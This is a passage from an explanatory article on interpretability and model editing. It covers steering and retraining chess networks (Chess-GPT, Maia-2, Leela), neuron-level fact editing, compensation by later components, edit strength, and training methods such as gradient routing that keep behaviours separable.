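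For example, suppose one of the 512 numbers in the residual stream averages 0.8 in the strong games and 0.3 in the weak ones. The skill vector has the difference, 0.5, in that place. The edit multiplies the vector by a scale, which worked best at 0.1 for the larger model, so it adds 0.05 to that number. Subtracting the vector should make the model play worse. If the scale is too large, the model produces random characters, so Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal.

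The models then played 5,000 games in each setting against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated at about 1300. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. A draw counted as half a win.

| Model and start of game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
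| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that the vector improved the win rate by up to 2.6 times. This figure is for the larger model after random moves, where its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, or about 230 Elo points. From the normal starting position, the same model gained only 2.7 percentage points, or about 23 Elo points. This smaller gain is roughly three standard errors, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. The smaller model's gain of 5.2 points is harder to explain by chance.

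The edited models scored better over whole games, so the edits did improve their decisions. However, all of these improvements were measured against a single weak opponent.

### Whether the vector adds skill

The skill vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about the board and can't compute a good move. It can only change how the model uses what it has already computed.

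According to Karvonen, the vector stops the model from imitating weak players. Chess-GPT predicts what the players in the text would do next, and people who start with 20 random moves are probably not strong. When Karvonen ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players. The model may therefore be able to play these positions better than it does, but predict weak moves because they fit the rest of the text.

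The win rates are consistent with this. The vector helped most after random openings, where the text suggested weak players, and had less to correct from the normal start. Karvonen adds that the average rating in the training games was 1690, which is above the model's level, so the model may not have been able to imitate stronger players.

The probe's 99.4% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe had only two answers to choose from and Karvonen trained it on ordinary games. It might classify any unusual board as weak play, even if the model doesn't treat it that way. The improvement in win rate is better evidence, because it shows the model could play these positions better without new training.

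The edit restored only about half of the performance the model lost when games began with random openings. In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the model may be worse at positions unlike those in its training games, or that a better edit might recover more, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Recovering strong moves in Maia-2

Maia-2 takes the player's rating as an input, which makes it easier to test whether a model lacks a skill or has it but doesn't use it. *Playing Dumb* compares Maia-2's play at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest level, then switches to the engine's best move at some higher level and keeps choosing it at every level above that.

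They first checked whether the model represents less about the board when it plays as a beginner. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as a fork or an attacked piece on a particular square. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. A probe trained on activations at the highest rating still reached about 93% at the lowest, so the information was still there when the model blundered.

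The researchers then tried two edits to make the model use it. The first retrained only the *policy layer*, the last set of weights, which contains 8.2% of the parameters and turns the final activations into move logits. They trained a separate copy for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the target at every rating. The second edit, a form of steering, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active when a concept is present, and multiplied their activations by a chosen factor.

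| Edit | Best move found, rating below 1200 | Best move found, rating 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Policy layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

When the researchers retrained the layer only on activations from the highest level, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at ratings below 1200. The low-rated activations must therefore contain most of the information needed to find the move with a simple weighted sum.

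This doesn't mean that Maia-2 normally adjusts its level of play in the policy layer. That layer doesn't receive the rating, which enters earlier, through the attention heads. By contrast, *UniMaia* (2026) uses written instructions to change a chess model's style, and the largest changes appear in the last layer before the policy head and in the head itself.

The gains are also specific to the selected positions. The researchers chose only positions where the unedited model finds the best move at the highest rating, so raising the rating would have done better than either edit. The experiment shows that editing can recover ability the model already has, but not that either edit makes Maia-2 stronger than its best setting.

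The retrained layers would also be difficult to use in a game. On positions that involved other concepts, they did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings, so a player would have to choose the right one of 71 layers before each move. The researchers could match layers to positions because they kept only positions in which the best move dealt with the concept and the beginner's move didn't. During a game, nobody knows in advance which concept the best move will involve. The tests cover single positions, not whole games, so the edits' effect on playing strength is unknown.

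### Solutions that Leela drops

Leela is trained to win, so imitation can't explain its mistakes in the same way. Yet it also fails to use some of what it computes. Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens to Leela on 10,000 chess puzzles and found many that an intermediate layer solved but the final policy got wrong. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

For a closer study, they collected 8,648 such positions from a larger pool of puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these positions. Leela's policy often gave its highest rating to a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. In 97.0% of the positions, however, its value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's top move.

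Sandmann and colleagues also read the policy halfway through the last layer, after its attention heads and before its feed-forward block, to find where the solutions disappear. At that point, the policy still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. Only the feed-forward block comes after that point, so it must be responsible for most of the losses, though over a third of the solutions had already disappeared.

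A later test supports this. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network in layer 2 and examined the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct move stayed close to what it was without steering. About three quarters of the improvement in its log odds appeared in the last layer. The early edit therefore seems to have worked mainly by making the last layer less likely to reject the solution.

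### Why the last layer usually helps

Deleting Leela's last layer would make it play much worse. In the tournament between the layers' policies, the policy just before the last layer was rated 1670 and the full network 2268. With a gap of almost 600 points, the shortened network should score only about 3% against the full one.

The same preference can be right in one position and wrong in another. Suppose the last layer adds 1 to the logit of every quiet move, and a sacrifice leads a quiet move by 0.5 before this layer. The network now chooses the quiet move, which is a mistake if the sacrifice wins and a correction if it is bad. Bad sacrifices are much more common than winning ones, so a general preference for safety improves most decisions.

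The last layer lowers the median probability of the solution from 26% to 16% on forgotten puzzles, and raises it from 47% to 80% on puzzles that Leela solves. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers sorted the puzzles by whether the last layer's answer was right. The tournament doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence that the layer helps overall.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that Leela's policy learns to imitate. An average of 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, so Leela's training goal didn't cause the mistakes. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the right move. They probably didn't, so the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games.

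The last layer therefore contributes to good decisions in most positions and to a particular kind of mistake in a few. To remove the mistake, an editor has to weaken the preference without losing the other things the layer does.

### Steering Leela away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues tried to do this with steering. They first needed a number for how much the policy favours safety. They took it from Stockfish 8, an older engine whose handwritten formula scores features of a position such as the safety of the king and threats against pieces. For a feature c, the policy's preference is

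P = Σ π(move) × [c(after the move) − c(before the move)],

where π is the probability of the move and the sum runs over all legal moves. P is the average change in the feature if the network draws its move from the policy.

In a position with two moves, a quiet move might improve the player's score for opponent threats by 20 points, and a sacrifice might worsen it by 30. If the policy gives the quiet move a probability of 60% and the sacrifice 40%, P is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, P rises to 15, so the policy now favours reducing threats.

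They then calculated the gradient of P for a layer's activations. They averaged it over all 64 squares in 10,000 positions from computer games and scaled it to a length of 1. The result is a direction v, and the edit is

h′ = h + α × m × v,

where h is the list of 768 activations at a square, m is the average length of such a list in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes the network care less about the feature.

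The best setting made the network respond less to the opponent's threats, using α = −0.5 just before the last layer. This is a large change, because it adds to each square's activations a vector half their typical length. The researchers chose the strength on a random half of the 10,000 puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The average share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions helped much less.

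With steering, the network solved 519 of the 10,000 puzzles that it had failed before, and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, which was not used to choose the setting.

But the edit did more than bring back forgotten solutions. In the set of 10,000, the edited model solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that, of the 519 newly solved puzzles, about 280 were forgotten ones and about 240 were not. Nearly half of the gain therefore can't come from restoring an answer that could already be read from an earlier layer with the logit lens.

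Steering may work simply by making the network choose more captures, checks and sacrifices. The solution starts with one of these in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so such a preference would raise the score even without better judgement. Sandmann and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing 31 of Stockfish's features. Features that were better at telling these moves from others also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicted, so the type of move explains only part of the effect.

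### What the puzzle gain leaves open

Sandmann and colleagues tested the steered network on puzzles, but they reported Elo ratings only for each layer's ordinary policy. We therefore don't know whether steering makes Leela play better.

Steering that improves puzzle results might not improve play in full games. If 5% of the positions in a game are like puzzles, an improvement of 3.9 percentage points on them gives about 0.2 more correct moves per 100. Steering would cancel that gain if it also made the network choose a worse move in just over 0.2% of the other positions. Finding a winning sacrifice usually matters more than avoiding a slightly inferior quiet move, so the net effect could still be positive, but measuring it would require playing full games.

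For the complete engine, the benefit would probably be small anyway. The unedited engine plays the right first move in 92.0% of the forgotten puzzles when it searches 128 positions, and in 97.8% when it searches 800. The edit matters mainly for someone who uses the policy without search.

### Better at puzzles, no better at chess

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, measured both puzzle accuracy and playing strength. They briefly trained the Leela network BT4 further, which changed weights throughout the network. Their results show how far the two measures can differ, although this training was not a targeted edit.

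In most versions, the network learned by playing against itself without search. Training raised the probability of moves that turned out better than expected. On its own, this can make a network keep playing the same few moves, so Miłosz and colleagues compared several ways to keep it exploring. An *entropy bonus* rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves. Their own method instead penalises it for giving up moves that the original network rated as promising. As a control, they trained one version directly on puzzle solutions. They tested all versions on puzzles outside this training set.

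| Further training | Puzzles solved | Elo compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 0 |
| Self-play with entropy bonus | 94.90% | −6 ± 8 |
| Self-play tied to the original policy | 94.87% | +12 ± 8 |
| Puzzle solutions | 96.80% | −258 ± 9 |

Both self-play versions in the table solved about one percentage point more of the puzzles than the original. The version with the entropy bonus showed no measurable gain in playing strength. The other gained about 12 points in strength, and a variant that used a different way of drawing moves during self-play gained about 17. These gains are small, and each comes from a single training run.

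Training on puzzle solutions raised accuracy by far the most but made the network a much weaker player. It lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original and won 169. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the weaker play to the training positions, which didn't come from the network's own games. Every puzzle has a winning move, which most positions in a game lack, so a network trained only on puzzles may learn to look for a forced win where there is none.

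The gap was even larger when they made the entropy bonus 100 times as strong as in the table. One such network still solved 83.1% of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the original, but it lost 933 of 1,000 games against the original. Both networks always played their most probable move, so the losses weren't caused by picking bad moves at random. A likely reason is that the winning move in a puzzle stands out clearly from the others. In ordinary positions, the best move is often only slightly better than the next, and a strong push towards equal probabilities can erase that difference.

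Steering Leela reduced the share of unsolved puzzles by about a third, from 11.4% to 7.5%. Training a different network on puzzle solutions reduced the share by almost half, but that network lost 258 Elo points. Steering won't necessarily lower Elo too, since the two experiments used different networks and methods. Still, a gain of this size on puzzles isn't enough to tell whether a network has become stronger or weaker.

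### Improvement starts from moves the network already considers

Miłosz and colleagues also examined which mistakes their self-play training corrected. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose wrongly, the correct move was its second choice. The version tied to the original policy corrected 29% of these. It corrected none of the 186 positions where the correct move ranked sixth or lower.

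The training mostly changed the order of moves that the original network already ranked near the top. It corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the original network gave the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%.

This fits the results from Chess-GPT and Maia-2, where the edits also brought out ability that the models already had. It doesn't prove that such training can never teach a network something new. Self-play can only reward moves that the network tries, and 2,000 training steps give it few chances to try an unlikely one, so longer training might teach it more.

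### Why weakening play takes less precision

In Chess-GPT's normal games, subtracting the skill vector lowered the larger model's score from 69.6% to 11.9%, a loss of about 490 Elo points. Adding the vector gained about 23 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the subtraction covered layers 1 to 15 and the addition only 11 to 15. But one would expect a large difference, since most positions have many more bad moves than good ones.

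Suppose a model chooses the best move in 90 of 100 positions, and each position has 30 other legal moves. An untargeted edit makes the model switch to a random other move in a tenth of the positions, regardless of whether its original choice was best. On average, the edit replaces nine best moves with worse ones and changes one bad choice, which has a 1 in 30 chance of becoming the best move. The model therefore plays much worse, choosing the best move in about 81 positions instead of 90.

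An edit improves play only if it corrects wrong choices at a much higher rate than it spoils right ones. In this example, the first rate must be more than nine times the second. Steering Leela produced a net gain on puzzles. It fixed 45% of the puzzles the network had failed and spoiled 1.5% of those it had solved, a ratio of about 31, when any ratio above 8 would have been enough. A network that was right 99% of the time would need a ratio above 99.

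The requirement is much lower for a model that is usually wrong. Maia-2 found the best move in only 14.4% of the selected positions at ratings below 1200, so an edit could spoil few correct moves. Even random features raised that share slightly, to 16.3%, after the researchers had tuned their number and strength.

Weakening a model in a particular way is harder. A practice opponent meant to play like a beginner has to make a beginner's mistakes and still find the moves that beginners find. Chess-GPT's lower win rate doesn't show whether the edited model does this or just plays badly. Karvonen could test this by checking whether subtracting the vector makes the model better at predicting weak players' moves. An edit meant to remove one skill, such as spotting knight forks, also has to leave other knight moves alone. Removing head 5 from Maia-3 affected those moves too.

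## Why an edit to an important component can miss its target or damage other behaviour

Editing a component that clearly matters for a behaviour can fail to change that behaviour, or can change it but damage other behaviour. Damage can occur because the component may serve other behaviours too. The edit may have little effect because later components undo part of it, or because the place where a behaviour shows up most clearly is a poor place to change it. The edit may also be too small or too large.

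### Facts that share neurons

Early results suggested that language models store different facts in mostly separate neurons. *Knowledge neurons* are neurons that supposedly store a particular fact, such as the capital of Canada. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) found about four per fact on average. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

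Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, found much more overlap. They added random noise to a prompt, which lowered the probability of the right answer, then restored the original activation of one neuron at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. In two small GPT-2 models, about 1% of the neurons contributed strongly to a given fact. GPT-2-small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so 1% is about 370. A criterion that selects 370 neurons is much looser than one that selects four, which may partly explain the greater overlap.

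For each relation, they then looked for the neuron that was important for the most facts. On average, this neuron mattered for 99.4% of the relation's facts in GPT-2-small and 94.8% in GPT-2-medium. Relations with similar meanings, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared important neurons. A neuron that matters for almost every fact about mother tongues can't be specific to one person. It may help the model produce the name of a language, which is the kind of shared feature that favours hubs during training.

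Changing such a neuron to give one person a new mother tongue could therefore change other people's too. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing 2,000 facts in GPT-2 XL with false ones. They retrained only the important neurons and penalised changes to the model's answers on protective examples. In the standard version, these examples shared the edited fact's relation but had different subjects.

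| Neurons retrained | Protective examples | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important 1% | Same relation | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Important 1% | Random | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| Random 1% | Same relation | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |

With random protective examples, the edit was just as effective but damaged other facts much more. An editor therefore has to know which behaviours share the neurons to protect them. The older method ROME scored 80.5 for specificity and 95.1 for generalization in the same comparison without selecting individual neurons, so choosing neurons was not the only way to get this result.

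### Gender stereotypes and gender facts

Protective examples help when the editor can list what needs protecting. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) studies a case where the behaviour that needs protecting is easy to overlook. A language model may continue both "The nurse identifies as" and "The sister identifies as" with "female". The first answer relies on a stereotype, while the second follows from the meaning of "sister". An edit against gender bias should change the first and keep the second.

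Researchers ranked neurons by how much each contributed to gender predictions based on stereotypes, and set the top 50 to zero in two models. The table shows the average probability of the expected answer before and after.

| Model | Stereotype prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
| OLMo-7B | 63.7% → 56.3% | 90.1% → 82.8% |

In OLMo, the edit removed as much factual knowledge as stereotype. Llama's ratio was better, but after the edit the model no longer preferred the right gender for about 10% of the factual prompts, all of which it had gotten right before. Zeroing only ten neurons in Llama lowered the stereotype probability by 4.1 percentage points and the factual probability by 1.4. This smaller edit did less harm per point of stereotype removed, but it removed very little.

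All of this would look like progress on a test that covers only stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze also found the overlap in larger circuits. The circuit for predicting gender from a stereotype could by itself fully reproduce the model's performance at predicting gender from a pronoun. The two behaviours may therefore use the same internal signal for gender. If so, a better ranking of the neurons would not separate them.

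### Masks that limit the damage

When tasks share neurons, the best response is to change fewer of the shared neurons in each edit. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm changing the most widely shared ones can do. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing ten neurons that were active across school subjects lowered accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model began to answer with brackets and other meaningless symbols. Zeroing ten task-specific neurons lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

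The editing method NMKE scores every neuron's contribution to the fact and builds a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros marking which neurons the edit may change. It selects neurons that contribute across many prompts and neurons that contribute strongly to at least one. The number it selects depends on how evenly the scores are spread. The update itself comes from an earlier method, AlphaEdit, which changes whole layers.

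Liu and colleagues applied both methods to Llama-3-8B, making one edit after another:

| Edits made | AlphaEdit: success / locality | NMKE: success / locality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 / 0.58 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.32 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.71 |

The mask did not help for the first ten edits. It helped later, because small side effects add up when every edit changes the same layers. A softer version, which changed every neuron in proportion to its score, did about as well as NMKE at 1,000 edits except on locality. After 2,000 edits, its success had fallen to 0.72 and its locality to 0.19, so leaving most neurons unchanged seems to matter.

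The mask slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. On a second collection of facts, NMKE's locality fell from 0.86 after ten edits to 0.38 after 2,000, while edit success rose from 0.92 to 0.98. The mask also has to include or exclude each neuron as a whole, even if that neuron contributes to both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour.

### Components that make up for a loss

An edit can also have less effect than the editor expects because other components *compensate* for it. A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the answer's logit by itself. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes in the rest of the network have restored the other 0.3.

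*The Hydra Effect* measured this in a seven-billion-parameter language model on factual questions. When the researchers removed a layer's attention output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally push down the model's top answer, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so this compensation doesn't require dropout.

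Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads while several models processed ordinary text. Later layers often compensated for the missing head, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes they overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, which raises all the logits when removing a component shrinks the final residual stream, as Oskin also noted. Suppose the answer has a logit of 15, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the stream enough for normalisation to scale all the logits up by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, so normalisation has restored 0.29 of the 0.5.

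This kind of repair does little to restore the model's preference for the answer. If the next-best word had a logit of 12 and the head contributed nothing to it, normalisation raises that logit to 12.24. The answer's lead then falls from 3 to 2.55, compared with 2.5 without normalisation.

More recent work has tried to find the responsible components in advance. Gong and colleagues remove the main heads and then look for heads that have become more important. On GPT-2-small's name-completion task, their method ranked a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based only on the intact model did so 67% of the time. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal these backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage that does.

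### Backup or released opposition

The word "backup" suggests a component that starts working when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many such components are already active and are working against the one that gets removed. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal of these core neurons gradually and fitted a line to each later component's contribution:

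E = b + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the difference between true and false is gone, and −1 when the core neurons have the values they would have for the opposite statement. The slope γ measures how the later component responds to this signal. If b is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. The component seems to compensate for the lost signal by adding 3 units of support, although its response to the signal never changed.

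Of 81 later components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at the strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a switch that turns on only after a failure, at least for these components. The researchers selected these components because they affect words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

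Released opposition may not explain all compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) distinguishes released opposition from increased contributions by the remaining components. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, these increases accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits the network recovered. The study also found compensation in a smaller model when the heads stayed active and only their weights were rounded, so milder edits can trigger it too.

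Compensation is a particular problem when later components restore the target behaviour but not the others. Suppose weakening a head directly lowers the target behaviour's logit by 2 and another behaviour's by 0.5. If later components restore 70% of the first loss and none of the second, the net losses are 0.6 and 0.5. The edit then weakens the other behaviour almost as much as the target, even though its direct effect on the target was four times as large. The editor can detect this by measuring the final output for both behaviours, and may need to weaken the compensating components as well.

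### Finding a behaviour and being able to change it

Many editing methods assume that a fact is best changed where the model stores or recalls it. ROME finds that place with *causal tracing*, which adds noise to the prompt and restores activations, much as Zhou and colleagues did for single neurons. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is little help in choosing which feed-forward layer to edit.

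A likely reason is that tracing and editing depend on different properties of a layer. Tracing finds where the information behind the old answer normally passes, whereas an edit only has to add a signal for the new answer somewhere that later layers can use it. Channel 55 in the maze network is an example from another kind of model. Removing it barely weakened cheese-seeking, but a strong false signal in it could redirect the mouse.

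In the experiment with random neurons, retraining a random 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons still installed the new fact 94.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the important neurons. The choice of neurons affected the model's answers to rephrased questions and to questions about unrelated facts far more than it affected whether the model gave the new answer.

The opposite failure occurs when a method locates neurons with too little influence to change a decision. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". Editing the neurons changed the probabilities substantially, but even in the set of sentences with the largest listed drop, the share of cases where the model preferred the correct form fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

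Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, argue that causal tracing is too coarse and focuses too much on the subject of a fact. In their example, after an edit changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model also answers "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics. Their method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its effect on the logit of the old answer. It then changes only the outgoing weights of the highest-scoring neurons and leaves the last layers unchanged to protect the model's fluency.

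In reported tests on three models, a neuron-level editing method had clearly better locality than ROME. Those tests almost always keep the subject and change the relation, and methods that focus on the subject are weakest in such cases. The method also changes fewer weights, which alone could reduce side effects. The result is a good argument for neuron-level editing, but it doesn't show that tracing a fact reliably identifies the best place to change it.

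### Four kinds of evidence about a component

Researchers often combine several tests before they assign a role to a component. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows that a component can pass three of them and still fail to give control over the behaviour:

- **Necessity:** removing the component damages the behaviour.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read relevant information from its activation.
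- **Reversibility:** restoring its normal activation repairs the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving its activation into another prompt moves the behaviour too.

Quirke's clearest example is a set of five attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, tested on questions that add or subtract clock times. Removing the heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value and harmed other tasks much less. A probe could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

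This head carried something general about the prompt, although it looks like a good place to change addition into subtraction or the reverse. Quirke copied its activations from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.21. Copying them from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34, so the first increase did not come from transferring addition.

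Eight heads and sets of heads passed the first three tests when their activations were restored in the prompt, but none passed the fourth. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and other components may carry an operation that transfers. To check whether this kind of intervention can work at all, Quirke used a vector known to represent a task. It raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The failures are therefore weak evidence that no transferable component exists, but much stronger evidence that the first three tests can't show that a component's operation transfers.

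### Edits that are too small or too large

An edit in the right place also needs the right strength. A small change may alter the logits without changing the chosen move, because that move still has the highest logit. A large change can push activations outside the range that later layers received in training. Steering Leela showed a version of this trade-off even at its best setting, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

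Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how narrow the useful range can be. They trained a 12-layer transformer on lists of chess moves, and it recommended legal moves 99.9% of the time. They then trained a probe to read the board from the residual stream. Subtracting the probe's direction for a piece on a particular square should remove that piece from the model's internal board. The edit is

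x′ = x − η × m × u,

where x is the activation, u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, m is the length of the activation after normalisation, and η sets the strength.

One experiment removed the piece the model would have moved in each of 500 games, which made its original move illegal on the edited board. The edit was scored by the total probability the model gave to moves that were legal on that board. If the edit strength η is too small, the model still picks moves for the missing piece, and if it is too large, the probability shifts to other illegal moves.

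With a suitable strength, the edit succeeded 92% of the time after the first move. The best strength at move x was close to

η = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x),

which gives 0.56 for x = 1, 0.39 for x = 2 and 0.30 for x = 5. A strength that suits the opening is therefore almost twice the best value a few moves later. The useful range also became narrower as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that later activations contain more detailed information, which a large edit overwrites, but they didn't test this explanation.

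The best reply to the problem of dose is that an editor can measure the dose. The formula predicts a good strength from game length alone, and the responses Ahmad and colleagues measured were nearly linear within the natural range of activations. They levelled off only after the signal had been more than fully reversed. But the chess test measured only whether moves were legal, and a strength that keeps moves legal could still make them worse.

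Measuring the size of an edit also matters for ablation, because setting a component to zero can strengthen the signal the edit is meant to remove. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 for true statements and 6 for false ones, so the neutral value is 4. Zero is twice as far from 4 as 2 is, in the same direction. Setting the neuron to zero therefore doubles the signal for "true" on a true statement, and on a false statement it replaces the signal for "false" with a double-strength signal for "true". Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the distinction without signalling either.

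### One hub and two behaviours

Sometimes no strength works. Suppose a chess network has a hub that favours sacrifices, and a second component that favours attacks on an exposed king. In one position, a sacrifice is a mistake, but the network prefers it to the best quiet move. In another position, a sacrifice wins, and the network correctly prefers it. An edit multiplies the hub's output by h and the king component's output by k, which are both 1 in the original network. The lead of each sacrifice over the quiet move, in logits, is:

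- bad sacrifice: 4h + k − 4
- good sacrifice: 3h + 2k − 4.5

In the original network, the bad sacrifice leads by 1 and the good one by 0.5. The editor wants to make the bad sacrifice's lead negative and keep the good one's positive.

| Edit | h | k | Bad sacrifice's lead | Good sacrifice's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hub slightly weaker | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hub weaker | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
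| Hub much weaker | 0.7 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Both changed | 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

If the editor weakens only the hub, the good sacrifice disappears when h falls to 0.83, but the bad one remains until h falls below 0.75. Between these values, the network plays both positions wrongly. Strengthening the hub keeps the good sacrifice but makes the bad one more likely. Although the hub matters more for the bad sacrifice, no change to the hub alone can remove it and keep the good one, because the good sacrifice starts with a smaller lead.

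The edit in the last row solves the problem by also strengthening the king component. Halving the hub's output lowers the good sacrifice's logit by 1.5, and the larger k raises it by the same amount. The bad sacrifice's logit drops by 2 and recovers only 0.75. This works because the king component helps the good sacrifice twice as much as the bad one, while the hub helps the bad one more.

A second component doesn't help if it affects the two positions in the same proportion as the hub. If the proportions are similar but not equal, the required edit can be too large to be safe. Suppose the second component adds 4 logits to the bad sacrifice and 3.2 to the good one, with the constants adjusted to keep the original leads the same. To get the same result, the editor would have to change h from 1 to −4 and k from 1 to about 5.7. The arithmetic still works, but these activations would be far outside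 the range seen in training.

Real edits must also preserve many more than two behaviours, and each behaviour adds a condition that the changes must satisfy. Zhou and colleagues use protective examples to meet these conditions approximately, with an optimiser that balances changes across hundreds of neurons or more. This protects only the behaviours that the examples represent, and it works best when the network contains components that affect the behaviours in clearly different proportions.

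### Training that keeps behaviours apart

Developers can try to create such components during training. The most direct method is *gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer chooses a region of the network for one behaviour. When a training example involves that behaviour, a mask blocks or reduces the gradients to the weights outside the region, so mainly the chosen region learns from it.

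In the chess example, training could use positions with unsound sacrifices to update one group of neurons and positions with sound sacrifices to update another. If the two groups learned separate things, an editor could later weaken the first without changing the second. Cloud and colleagues used the method to train small language models so that ablation could remove parts of what they had learned. In a simple grid world, they also trained an agent to use separate modules for reaching different kinds of target. The separation worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant examples.

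The main drawback of gradient routing is that someone has to choose the behaviours before training and label examples of them, so it can't help with a property that nobody thought of in advance. Keeping behaviours apart is also somewhat less efficient than sharing hubs, since two regions may each have to learn a feature that one could have supplied to both.

*Self-ablation* doesn't require such labels. During training, it lets only the most relevant neurons and attention heads in each layer contribute to a prediction, so the model learns to work with a few at a time. Ferrao and colleagues (2025) tried this on small language models trained on children's stories. The models had smaller circuits and more specialised neurons, and their predictions were only slightly worse. But the models became less sparse overall, so greater specialisation didn't reduce the number of active neurons. Self-ablation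 also doesn't let the developer choose which behaviours end up in different components.

*Weight-sparse transformers* force most weights throughout the network to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which limits how many behaviours it can affect. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same prediction error. The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, which makes the method impractical for training large models.
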